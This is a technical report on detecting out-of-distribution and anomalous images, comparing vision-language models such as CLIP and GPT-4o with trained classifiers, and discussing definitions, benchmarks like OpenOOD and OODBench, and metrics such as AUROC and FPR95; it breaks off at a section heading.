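# Detecting anomalous and out-of-distribution images: large vision-language models compared with classical uncertainty methods

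## What is being detected, and by which kinds of model

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input falls outside the data or the classes that a machine-learning system is meant to handle. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, networks that learn from labelled photographs to assign each new photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Since about 2021, researchers have also applied vision-language models to the problem. These models learn from images and text together and can take the list of classes as words.

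Suppose a system sorts photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 60,000 small colour images. The classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The system is then given a photograph of a cat under heavy random noise, a sharp photograph of a centipede, and a tangle of random black lines. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, used both noisy cats and random lines as test images, though they showed the lines to models whose task was to read electrocardiograms.

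A good system labels the noisy cat "cat" as long as enough of the animal is visible. Its confidence should fall as the noise increases, and past some point it should give no label, even though that may discard a correct answer. It should reject the centipede, either by returning "unknown" or by passing the image to a person. All ten labels are wrong for the centipede however clear the picture is, so rejecting it loses no correct answer. The system should also reject the tangle of lines.

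### Two kinds of shift

Most classifiers are trained on the assumption that the images they receive in use will come from the same distribution as the training images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. Data that fit it are in-distribution (ID), and data that break it are out-of-distribution (OOD). Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes while the set of possible labels stays the same, as when noise, blur, a new camera or a change of artistic style makes a known class look different. Under semantic shift, the distribution of labels, P(Y), changes because the image shows something that belongs to none of the known classes, and P(X) changes with it.

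Yang and colleagues require that OOD images share no labels with the training data, so they plainly do not mean the condition that P(Y) differs to cover a week in which users upload twice as many cats as usual, although read literally it would. The noisy cat is a covariate shift, and the centipede is a semantic shift. The tangle of lines is both, because it is not a photograph and shows none of the ten things. A line drawing of a cat would be only a covariate shift. The terms vary between papers, and Wang and Nalisnick use "concept shift" for what this report calls semantic shift.

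Researchers usually want a model to label images correctly despite covariate shift, but to decline to label them under semantic shift. Yang and colleagues also define OOD images more broadly, as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For example, the owner of a medical classifier may want it to refuse any scan that departs from the training scans, even one that shows a familiar disease. Under that policy, the noisy cat image also counts as OOD.

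### Five tasks, four questions

Five research communities worked on versions of this problem, largely separately and under overlapping names. Yang and colleagues distinguish these communities' tasks by four criteria: whether the shift to be detected is covariate or semantic, whether the known data form one class or many, whether the system must also classify the known images, and whether it sees all the data at once or trains before it sees the test images. The table applies these criteria to each task and lists a typical benchmark. Several of the benchmarks use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

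| Task | Shift | Known data | Must label known images | Test images | Typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, sensory | Covariate | One whole, "normal" | No | Come after training | Intact and defective industrial products |
| Anomaly detection, semantic | Semantic | One whole, "normal" | No | Come after training | One MNIST digit against the other nine |
| Novelty detection | Semantic | One class or many | No | Come after training | Six MNIST digits known, four novel |
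| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Many classes | Yes | Come after training | The same six and four, plus accuracy on the six |
| OOD detection | Semantic, as a rule | Many classes, as a rule | Yes, as a rule | Come after training | CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers |
| Outlier detection | Either | The majority of the data | No | All present at once | One MNIST digit with a few others mixed in |

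Applied to the ten-class sorter, anomaly detection would treat cats, trucks and the other classes as one normal class and flag only the centipede. Novelty detection would also flag the centipede, but its users want to keep it, perhaps as the start of an eleventh class. Outlier detection suits someone who wants to clean a folder of mixed uploads before training anything.

Open-set recognition and OOD detection both require a system to classify images from known classes, such as cats and dogs, and reject images from unknown ones, such as centipedes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two address the same problem but follow different conventions. Open-set researchers usually treat some classes in a dataset as known and the rest as unknown, and they discourage extra training data. OOD researchers treat one dataset as known and others as unknown, checking that no class appears in both the known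 and unknown data. They also allow a wider range of methods, including training on examples of unknown images.

Papers define these terms differently. Another survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), uses "anomaly detection" for perceptual oddities and "OOD detection" for semantic shift, whereas Yang and colleagues put both kinds of shift under anomaly detection. Wang and Nalisnick use "anomaly detection" for a test in which the model must sort images into the CIFAR-10 classes and reject images of other things from the same source collection. Under the four questions, this test is open-set recognition. When comparing results across papers, it is safer to answer the four questions for each experiment than to rely on its label.

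Research with vision-language models has since concentrated on two of these tasks. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted the papers at leading venues, up to June 2024, that applied such models to each task. They found thirteen on OOD detection, six on sensory anomaly detection, two on semantic anomaly or novelty detection, one on outlier detection and none on open-set recognition. They attribute the lack of open-set papers to OOD researchers adopting the open-set practice of splitting one dataset by class, which left nothing to distinguish the two fields. This small count indicates which tasks researchers worked on, but gives little evidence of which ones they had solved.

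### Why these are tests of uncertainty

A classifier that cannot reject images will give an image of a centipede one of its ten labels even if none of them fits, and the label doesn't show that it is less reliable than any other. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes classifiers as failing silently in this way, with high confidence in wrong answers. It sets out two related problems, predicting whether a classifier will mislabel an image and predicting whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data. A useful measure of the classifier's uncertainty should help with both.

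A classifier can be confidently wrong about an image that is not out of distribution. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates overconfidence with two images from the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier EfficientNet labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other "stone wall" with 88%, and both labels were wrong.

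Foreign images are a useful test because the right behaviour is known in advance, whereas nobody can say how confident a model should be about a particular blurry photograph of a dog. If none of a model's ten labels covers centipedes, any label it gives to a picture of one is wrong, and a researcher needs only a second dataset to produce thousands of such cases. Corrupted images are similarly convenient because the experimenter can increase the noise in steps and check whether the model's uncertainty rises with its errors.

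The uncertainty a model has about such images is usually divided into two kinds: aleatoric, which comes from chance or noise, and epistemic, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word. For images, Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, identify aleatoric uncertainty with noise in the observation, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty with ignorance about which model produced the data. Enough data can remove the ignorance but not the noise. They also state that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify images unlike the training data, so a detector needs epistemic uncertainty.

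In symbols, aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that remains in the true conditional distribution of labels,

p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x),

even for someone who knows that distribution exactly. Epistemic uncertainty covers the distance between this ideal and the predictor that training actually delivers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman break that distance into two gaps. One separates the ideal from the best predictor within the chosen family of models, and the other separates that best predictor from the one that training found with limited data.

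If the training distribution contains no centipedes, then p(x) for the centipede image is either zero, which leaves the right-hand side of the formula undefined, or so close to zero that the data don't determine the class probabilities. The model then has no true probabilities over the ten classes to approximate. A spread-out prediction can still serve as a warning, but only indirectly, because it indicates uncertainty about which of the ten labels applies, when in fact none does.

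The noisy cat involves both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so it and the centipede do not separate cleanly into one case of each. The noise destroys information, and training cannot recover an ear that the pixels no longer show. But a classifier trained only on clean photographs has had no examples of such noise, so part of its uncertainty is epistemic, and training on noisy images might remove that part. Wang and Nalisnick make much the same point about corrupted images, which differ from clean training data and are also ambiguous to look at.

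The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate cleanly once a second feature is available, and uncertainty that looked irreducible then disappears. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) finds no precise definition behind either term, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the usual equation of epistemic with reducible uncertainty. The two terms are still useful for asking why a model should be unsure about an image, but they are a poor basis for sorting images into two groups.

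### Calibration and selective prediction

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Among all the images to which a calibrated model assigns confidence c, a fraction c have the right label:

P(answer correct | confidence = c) = c.

If the sorter is calibrated and labels a hundred noisy photographs with 70% confidence each, about seventy of the labels should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, not individual ones. A classifier that is right on 90% of photographs and reports 90% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated on those photographs, but its confidence does not indicate which tenth is wrong. None of the sorter's ten labels is right for a centipede, so the only calibrated confidence in each label is zero. The ten probabilities cannot all be zero because they sum to one, so the largest is always at least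 0.1.

In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is confident. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the idea, under the name of classification with a reject option, to work from 1970. The outcome is described by the share of images the model answers and its accuracy on those images. Suppose a classifier would label 70 of 100 noisy photographs correctly, but it declines to answer on 30, of which it would have got 25 wrong and 5 right. It then gets 65 of the remaining 70 right. Its accuracy on answered images rises from 70% to about 93%, but it gives five fewer correct answers.

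*Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses the term "selective classification" for doubt about inputs within the training distribution and "OOD detection" for identifying inputs from outside it. A product may handle both with one "unknown" button, but an evaluation has to measure them separately, because a classifier trained on cats and not centipedes should reject most images of centipedes but few slightly noisy images of cats.

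### Three kinds of model

A trained classifier takes an image and nothing else. For the ten-class sorter it might be a ResNet, a common type of image network, that has learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images. Training adjusts the network until it gives those images their correct labels. Its last layer produces one raw number z per class, and a function called softmax turns these into positive numbers that sum to one:

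p(class i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10)).

The largest of the ten outputs gives the label, and its size is the obvious candidate for a measure of confidence. The label set, the list of class names the model chooses from, is built into the network, so adding "centipede" would require a new output and more training.

A contrastive vision-language model takes an image and a piece of text and scores how well they match. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Training on a very large collection of captioned images moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a photograph, the user puts each of the ten class names into a short phrase, such as "a photo of a cat", compares the image's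 vector with those of the ten phrases, and picks the phrase with the highest similarity. Anyone can change the classes by editing the text, without retraining the model.

A generative vision-language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. Developers train it on large collections of images and text, then tune it to follow instructions. The user lists the ten classes in the prompt and asks for one of them. Because the answer is free text, the model can also reply "unknown" or "none of these classes", even if the prompt doesn't mention that option. In their main tests, Wang and Nalisnick use only this text, so they get either a classification or a rejection for each image, without a graded score.

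For both kinds of vision-language model, OOD comes to mean "outside the class names the user supplied", because almost no image can safely be assumed to be outside the training data. Wang and Nalisnick make this point about the generative kind. A ResNet trained on clean CIFAR-10 images has certainly not seen the corrupted or foreign test images, while for a model like GPT-4o they describe prior exposure as "unknown but very likely". The ten-class ResNet has no output for "centipede" and has never had a labelled example of one. GPT-4o may well be able to name the animal, in which case the test examines whether it rejects all ten labels even when the prompt asks for one of them.

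## Deciding what counts as out-of-distribution and choosing test images

The centipede photograph is out-of-distribution (OOD) for the ten-class ResNet because its training data contains no centipedes and none of its ten labels fits. For GPT-4o, probably only the second reason applies. Anyone comparing the two systems has to specify which reason makes an image OOD, because that determines which images belong in the test and how to interpret a wrong answer.

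### Three definitions

On the oldest definition, an image is OOD if it comes from a distribution other than the one that supplied the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found no formal version of this in earlier work and wrote one. It concerns pairs (x, y) of an image and its label. A distribution of such pairs is OOD relative to the ID distribution if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region D with

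∬_D p_OOD(x, y) dx dy > δ, and ∬_D p_ID(x, y) dx dy < ε for every ε > 0.

One can draw a region that contains as much of the OOD data as one likes and none of the ID data. For example, a photograph of a car labelled "car" has zero probability in a dataset of animals.

The formula applies to whole distributions, so it can't be used to classify a single photograph as OOD. It also seems too broad, because a collection of badly blurred dog photos could count as OOD relative to a collection of sharp ones, and Zhang and colleagues want to keep blurred dogs in-distribution. For image classification, they instead define an image as OOD if its true label is missing from the list of known classes.

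A researcher can check whether an image is outside the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier, because the 50,000 training images are public and few enough to search. This is rarely possible for vision-language models. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined 93 models from 28 families and found only 50 whose developers had published a checkable list of training data that included COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs. They could not establish whether Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 were trained on COCO, and GPT-4o and Gemini are closed models.

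Researchers working on CLIP decide whether an image is out-of-distribution by the user's list of class names instead of the training data. Miyai and colleagues argue that CLIP's knowledge is so broad that neither its training data nor its ability to generalise is relevant to which images a user wants rejected. This label-set definition is easy to apply because a person can compare the picture with the list. Disputes are mostly about what the class names cover. For example, if the list contains "automobile" and "truck", it is not obvious which of them, if either, includes a pickup.

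Lin and colleagues reject both approaches for large vision-language models. The categories in the training data are open-ended, so nobody can list the missing ones, and a collection of very rare things may contain nothing new to the model. They instead ask whether the model has properly learned to connect an object, as it appears in the image, with its name. An object in the image counts as OOD if it is neither the main subject nor related to it, or if it appears in a variant or abnormal form. They reason that training text mostly describes the main subject in its usual form, so the model learns little about the rest.

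The three definitions classify the centipede photograph differently. Judged by training data, it is OOD for the ResNet and probably ID for GPT-4o, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that. Judged by the label set, it is OOD for both models while the list has ten names, but becomes ID for GPT-4o if the user adds "centipede". Under the weak-learning definition of Lin and colleagues, it is ID because the animal is sharp, typical and the main subject. The same centipede half hidden under a leaf at the edge of a garden party photograph would be OOD under that definition, whatever names the user had listed.

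Under the label-set definition, an image is out-of-distribution if its subject is not on the list of labels, even if the model was trained on many similar images. A vision-language model can detect this by recognising the centipede and checking it against the list, so the task should be easier for a model that is better at recognising centipedes. The ResNet can only detect that the image differs from its training images. An experimenter who runs both on the same photographs can compare how often each declines to label an image, but the two models rely on different abilities to do so.

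A high rejection rate under the label-set definition also gives little evidence about how a model would handle something absent from its training data. Testing that would require pictures of things that did not exist, or had not been photographed, when its training ended.

### How the standard benchmarks are built

A benchmark for OOD detection combines a test set of known classes with one or more sets of OOD images. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evaluations in more than a hundred recent papers and found hardly any consistency in which sets researchers had combined. OpenOOD v1.5 specifies which sets to combine.

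| Known classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K, the usual thousand-class version of ImageNet, keeps its 1.2 million training images unchanged so that researchers can use existing trained classifiers. Of the 50,000 validation images, 45,000 serve as in-distribution test images and 5,000 are for tuning. SSB-hard supplies 49,000 out-of-distribution images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the thousand classes come. NINCO is much smaller, with 5,879 hand-picked images. ImageNet-200 keeps 200 of the thousand classes and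 uses the same out-of-distribution images, which reduces computation. Its 200 class names also fit more easily than a thousand into a prompt for a generative model.

"Near" and "far" mean different things in the table's CIFAR and ImageNet rows. In the CIFAR rows, they describe similarity in content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near because they show individual objects, as CIFAR-10 does, while digits, textures and scenery are far because they differ from it in subject and in low-level image statistics. ImageNet covers so much that Zhang and colleagues could not separate the OOD sets this way, so they sorted them by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD images are therefore harder on ImageNet partly by construction, and the ordering may not carry over to a vision-language model. A set that is hard for a ResNet because its objects share textures with known classes might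 be easy for a model that can name the objects.

OpenOOD also uses separate images for tuning and testing. Some researchers had tuned their detectors on the same images they later reported results for. The ImageNet benchmarks reserve 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for tuning, and the CIFAR benchmarks reserve 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories. Some methods also train on examples of out-of-distribution images, and the categories of those images must not reappear in the test. In the first version of OpenOOD they did, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Developers of large vision-language models don't promise that their training data excludes the test categories, so a strict comparison has to assume that the model has an advantage of unknown size.

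A further variant, full-spectrum detection, adds covariate-shifted images of the known classes and counts them as ID. For ImageNet-1K the additions come from three sources:

- ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and from which OpenOOD samples 10,000 images spread over the 75 combinations;
- ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in other styles;
- ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of photographs for the same thousand classes.

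In the full-spectrum benchmark, a system that rejects a blurred dog makes an error. The same rejection would be correct for someone who wants every unusual image set aside, so the choice between the standard and full-spectrum benchmarks depends on what the detector is for.

Research on CLIP mostly used ImageNet as the in-distribution data and other datasets as the out-of-distribution data. Miyai and colleagues suspect that this is too easy, because the out-of-distribution images differ so much in meaning from the known ones. More recent work splits ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown, as in the pairing of ImageNet-10 (ten classes) with ImageNet-20 (twenty classes). Because both sets come from ImageNet, differences in photographic style help the detector less.

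### Faults in the test images

The most damaging fault in an OOD set is the presence of known classes. This happens easily because the dataset's makers labelled it for another purpose. Places365 has one label per scene, so a photograph labelled as a street may well show an automobile, which is a known class for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 images from Places365 and 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet because of such overlaps before using the two datasets with CIFAR. For ImageNet, they report that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO in 2023 in response to noise in earlier OOD sets.

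A little arithmetic shows what such noise does to a result. Suppose a share π of the supposed OOD images show a known class after all, and a share α of the supposed ID images show none. Take a detector that judges the content of every image correctly, and score it by AUROC, the chance that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. It orders a pair correctly when both images are what they claim to be, ties when one of them is not, and gets the order wrong when neither is. Its AUROC is

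(1 − α)(1 − π) + ½[(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)] = 1 − (α + π)/2.

When π is 10% and α is 2%, a flawless detector reaches only 94%. A detector that scores 97% on the same images must be exploiting some other difference between the two collections, such as resolution or photographic style, rather than recognising classes better. Differences of a point or two among the highest-scoring detectors may therefore reflect errors in the images more than the quality of the detectors.

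ID images can also have several correct labels. An ImageNet photograph labelled "desk" may also show a keyboard and a mouse, which are ImageNet classes too. A softmax classifier has to divide a total probability of one among these classes. This lowers its largest output, so a detector based on that output scores the image as more likely to be out-of-distribution. A generative model that answers "keyboard" correctly accepts the image as ID, but its answer counts as an error when classification accuracy is measured.

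Even with clean labels, an out-of-distribution set usually differs from the known one in more than its subjects. Zhang and colleagues excluded two once-popular sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because resizing had left visible artefacts that a detector could use to reject the images regardless of their content. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a better pair. Both were drawn from Tiny Images, so they differ mainly in subject. In the full-spectrum variant, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images of known classes to ImageNet-1K. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, which suggests that those methods had been responding partly to unfamiliar appearance and not only to unfamiliar classes.

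ImageNet-O contains images selected because they fooled a particular ResNet-50 using a specific detection score. Zhang and colleagues exclude it as biased because it puts models resembling that ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. They raise a similar objection to a method by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv that grades out-of-distribution images by how difficult they are for each classifier and detector, since two detectors would then be tested on different images at the same difficulty grade.

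The last fault applies mainly to large pre-trained models. OpenOOD assumes that a classifier learns only from the ID training images, and Zhang and colleagues have to make an exception for CLIP and for DINOv2, an image model trained on a large unlabelled collection. For such models, overlap with the test can mean that the training data contained the exact picture, the picture with its correct name, or merely the class. The direction of the bias is also unclear. A model that saw the ID test images with their labels would be unusually confident about them, which would make its detection look better than it is. A model that saw the OOD images with their names could more easily tell that they don't belong on the label list, which the label-set definition allows but the training-data definition rules out. Nobody can measure any of this for undisclosed training data. Lin and colleagues measured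 one narrow kind of overlap for open models while defending a benchmark built on their own definition.

### OODBench and weakly learned objects

Lin and colleagues took their images from four annotated collections. COCO and LVIS show everyday scenes, while nuScenes and Cityscapes show streets from a car. Each benchmark item pairs an image with a category, such as a kitchen photograph with "spoon", so one photograph can supply both ID and OOD pairs.

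To find weakly learned pairs they used two scoring models, CLIP and BLIP-2, and an argument about what such models compute. A contrastive model learns by picking, from N candidate texts, the one that belongs to a given image. If one text comes from the distribution p(c | x) of texts for that image and the rest come from the general distribution p(c), the best possible guess weights each candidate by p(c | x)/p(c). A perfectly trained model's score f must then satisfy

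f(x, c) = τ · log[p(c | x)/p(c)] + b(x),

where τ is a constant and b(x) depends on the image alone. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of image and text, a measure of how much more often they occur together than chance would produce. A low score should thus mean a weak connection.

Each scoring model flags a pair if its score S(x, c) falls below a threshold T = 0.05, or if another category scores higher for the same image. Pairs flagged by exactly one model form the simple set, OOD-S, and pairs flagged by both form the hard set, OOD-H. People then checked samples against the definition. The ID set consists of image-category pairs, matched at random, that neither model flagged.

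The theory does not fully justify either rule. As Lin and colleagues point out, the term b(x) cancels when comparing two categories for the same image, but a fixed threshold compares scores across images, where b(x) can differ. Under the rule about higher-scoring categories, only one category per image can have the top score, so in a photograph of a person, a dog and a cup, each scoring model must flag at least two of the three, even if it recognizes all three clearly. The formula as written therefore puts some ordinary objects in the OOD set only because another object in the same image scores higher.

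For each pair, the model answers "Does this image contain a [class]?" and the same question with "not contain", and a program looks for "yes" or "no" in the reply. The two questions have opposite answers, so a model that always says yes gets exactly half right. The test has about 40,000 questions, 22,000 in OOD-S and 18,000 in OOD-H. Lin and colleagues ran it on ten models released by early 2025, all since superseded. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of them.

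| Model | ID | OOD-S | OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 |
| Gemini | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.67 | 73.01 | 66.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35 | 64.65 | 68.70 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66 | 72.37 | 58.49 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79 | 64.54 | 63.22 |

GPT-4o scores 65% on OOD-H, which is poor given that chance is 50%. Most of its errors there are false positives rather than misses, since its recall is 71% and its precision is 64%. LLaVA-NeXT's recall is only 41%. Every model's score changes more between ID and OOD-S than between OOD-S and OOD-H. Qwen2.5-VL improves on OOD-H, the supposedly harder set, although the paper's text describes a decline for every model.

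The wording of the prompt also affects scores considerably. When Lin and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's accuracy on OOD-H rose from 63.54% to 73.45%, while GPT-4o's accuracy on the ID questions fell from 91.95% to 78.13%. These shifts of roughly 10 and 14 points are a substantial fraction of the gap the benchmark is meant to measure.

#### How much of the fall is selection?

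A test made of items that some models failed will be hard for similar models, even without a distribution shift. Imagine 1,000 image-category pairs, all of the same kind. CLIP fails on 200 of them. A second model fails on 80, and because the two learned from similar data, 60 of those are among CLIP's 200. The second model is therefore right on 97.5% of the pairs that CLIP passed (780 of 800) but only 70% of the pairs that CLIP failed (140 of 200). This drop of 27.5 points is about the size of GPT-4o's, although the example involves no distribution shift.

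Some of the tested models closely resemble the scoring models. The paper's table lists CLIP as the image encoder for both LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL. To see whether the choice of scorer mattered, Lin and colleagues re-sorted the COCO pairs with GroupViT and LiT in place of CLIP and BLIP-2. GPT-4o's accuracy on the resulting OOD set was 75.86% instead of 73.66%, and Gemini's barely changed, so the result doesn't depend on CLIP in particular. But GroupViT and LiT also learned to match images with text and probably share many of the same weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of distribution shift from the effect of how the images were selected.

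Two design choices, the number of scoring models and the threshold, strengthen this worry. The tested models did best on pairs selected with one scoring model. With two, accuracy fell markedly, and with three it rose again for all but one of the models examined. If agreement among scorers identified data further from training, a third scorer should have lowered accuracy further, or at least not raised it. Lin and colleagues conclude that two scorers come closest to the true OOD distribution, citing as evidence that the tested models do worst with two. They chose the threshold in a similar way. They tried three values with Llama-3.2-Vision on nuScenes and preferred the one that gave the widest gap between OOD-S and OOD-H, 7.44 points against less than two for the others. In effect, the sets were chosen partly for the decline in accuracy between them.

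#### The three validation arguments

Lin and colleagues anticipate the charge that their data are merely difficult and offer three arguments that they are OOD.

OODBench measures training overlap by checking whether models' training text mentions the categories it flags in each image. Models usually train on the training half of COCO, while OODBench uses the validation half, so it applied its selection method to the training half for this check. It then collected all the text attached to the selected images, including captions and dialogues, from the training data of the 50 models that could be checked. An image and its flagged category counted as overlapping if any of the image's text mentioned that category. For 49 of the 50 models, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for overlap was at most 5%, and OODBench infers that at least 89% of comparable open models would show the same.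 With a limit of 2%, only 27 models pass and the inferred share falls to 39%. Both inferences treat the models as independent draws, although they come from about fourteen families whose members share much of their training data.

The overlap figures are the best evidence that training text doesn't mention the flagged objects, but they lack a control. Captions leave out most things in most photographs, so the argument needs to show that the ID pairs are mentioned much more often than the OOD pairs. A caption that omits the spoon in one kitchen photograph also doesn't mean that the model learned little about spoons, since the captions of thousands of other photographs will have named them.

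The second argument extends this finding to the validation half. For each category, Lin and colleagues measured the statistical distance between the image features of OOD pairs from the two halves. The distances ranged from 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.21 × 10⁻⁴, below the 4.47 × 10⁻⁴ found between random splits of the training half. This evidence is convincing for COCO, but it doesn't cover the street scenes of nuScenes and Cityscapes, which need a separate argument.

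The third argument relies on behaviour for GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data are secret. Both models do significantly worse on the OOD pairs, and their drops in accuracy are within the range of those of two open reference models. This doesn't seem to distinguish shift from difficulty, since difficult but ordinary items would also lower every model's accuracy. The reference models, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, are also successive versions from one developer, which makes them a narrow basis for generalising about how open models respond.

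In a more direct test of difficulty, Lin and colleagues used YOLOv8, an object detector, to collect 2,641 COCO objects that it found hard, and tested nine models on them. Accuracy fell by between 6 points (Gemini) and 33 (LLaVA-NeXT), compared with 12 to 28 points on the OOD-H pairs from COCO. Models that lost the most accuracy on the hard objects tended to lose the least on OOD-H, and the two sets shared only 206 items, about 4% of the COCO pairs in OOD-H. This shows that OOD-H differs from the examples that are hard for YOLOv8. Lin and colleagues take it as proof that their data differ in kind from hard examples, but an object detector and a contrastive model have different weaknesses, so each would be expected to select items that are hard for similar models. Five of the nine models also did worse on the hard objects than on OOD-H, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only OOD-H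 lies outside what the models have learned.

Selection therefore almost certainly explains some of the fall, but we can't tell how much from the published experiments. In a cleaner test, researchers would choose pairs by a property that no model judged, such as the size of the object, how much of it is hidden, or whether the training captions mention it, and then check whether accuracy varies with that property.

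Whatever its cause, the fall is in how well the models recognize objects. The spoon in the kitchen belongs to a category that is familiar to the model and named in the question, and the correct answer is "yes". Although Lin and colleagues call their data semantic OOD, most of it is covariate shift in the sense used by Yang and colleagues, and in their own review of earlier benchmarks they describe OODBench as a test of robustness under covariate shift. The model is never asked whether it is unsure, and the scoring counts only "yes" or "no". A model that missed a third of these objects but reported low confidence on exactly those would be good at detecting its own failures, yet it would get the same score as one that missed them with full confidence.

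## Measuring detection and setting a threshold

Most evaluations of OOD detection, unlike OODBench, start from a detection score, a single number per image that is higher when the image looks more in-distribution. The score might be the ResNet's largest softmax output, CLIP's similarity for the best-matching class name, or a percentage that GPT-4o states in its answer. The user picks a threshold, and the system accepts every image that scores at or above it and rejects the rest.

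### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Suppose the ten-class sorter receives nine photographs. Five show known classes and score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, with the noisy cat scoring lowest. The other four show a centipede and other things outside the ten classes, and score 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20.

AUROC compares every known image with every foreign one, which makes 20 pairs. The known image scores higher in 16 of them and one pair ties at 0.90, so

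AUROC = (16 + ½ · 1) / 20 = 0.825.

The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold falls. The area equals the result of the pair count, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept at least 95% of ID images. With only five ID images, the system must accept all five, so the threshold drops to 0.40. It then also accepts two of the four OOD images, and FPR95 is 50%. Without the noisy cat, the threshold could stay at 0.70 and FPR95 would be 25%, while AUROC would rise only to 0.906. FPR95 thus depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, and mislabelled photographs tend to be among them.

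AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged, as *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes. It is therefore suitable for comparing scores on different scales, such as a softmax output with a similarity or a stated percentage.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so it doesn't show how far apart the two groups' scores are. A detector that gives every ID image 0.51 and every OOD image 0.49 has a perfect AUROC, but a small error in the threshold would make it misclassify every image in one group. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, therefore propose AUTC, which averages both error rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1. It rewards wide separation, but as they acknowledge, it changes when the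 scores are rescaled, even if every decision stays the same, so it is a poor choice for comparing different kinds of model. A plot of both groups' scores also shows how far apart they are, without this drawback.

### Which class is positive

The false positive rate (FPR) depends on which class a paper treats as positive. This report treats ID as positive, so a false positive is an OOD image that the system accepts. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive in OpenOOD v1.5, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images that the system flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. For the nine photographs, the system has to flag everything that scores 0.90 or less to catch all four foreign images. That includes three of the five known images, so FPR95 is 60% under their convention, compared with 50% under this report's.

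Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers treat in-distribution images as the positive class, some treat out-of-distribution images as positive, and some don't specify. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels. FPR95 values from the two conventions are not comparable, even though lower is better in both.

*Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) seems to mix two conventions for FPR95, one that treats ID as the positive class and one that treats OOD as positive. It attributes a rise in GPT-4o's FPR95 to a few ID images with doubtful labels, which implies that ID is positive. But its FPR95 figures for a trained classifier come from the OpenOOD leaderboard, where OOD is positive. The AUROC columns of that comparison are safer to use.

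A practical reason to treat ID as the positive class is that the threshold then depends only on ID images, which the owner of a system has. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold depends on the OOD test images and changes whenever the researcher uses different ones.

### Precision and the share of foreign images

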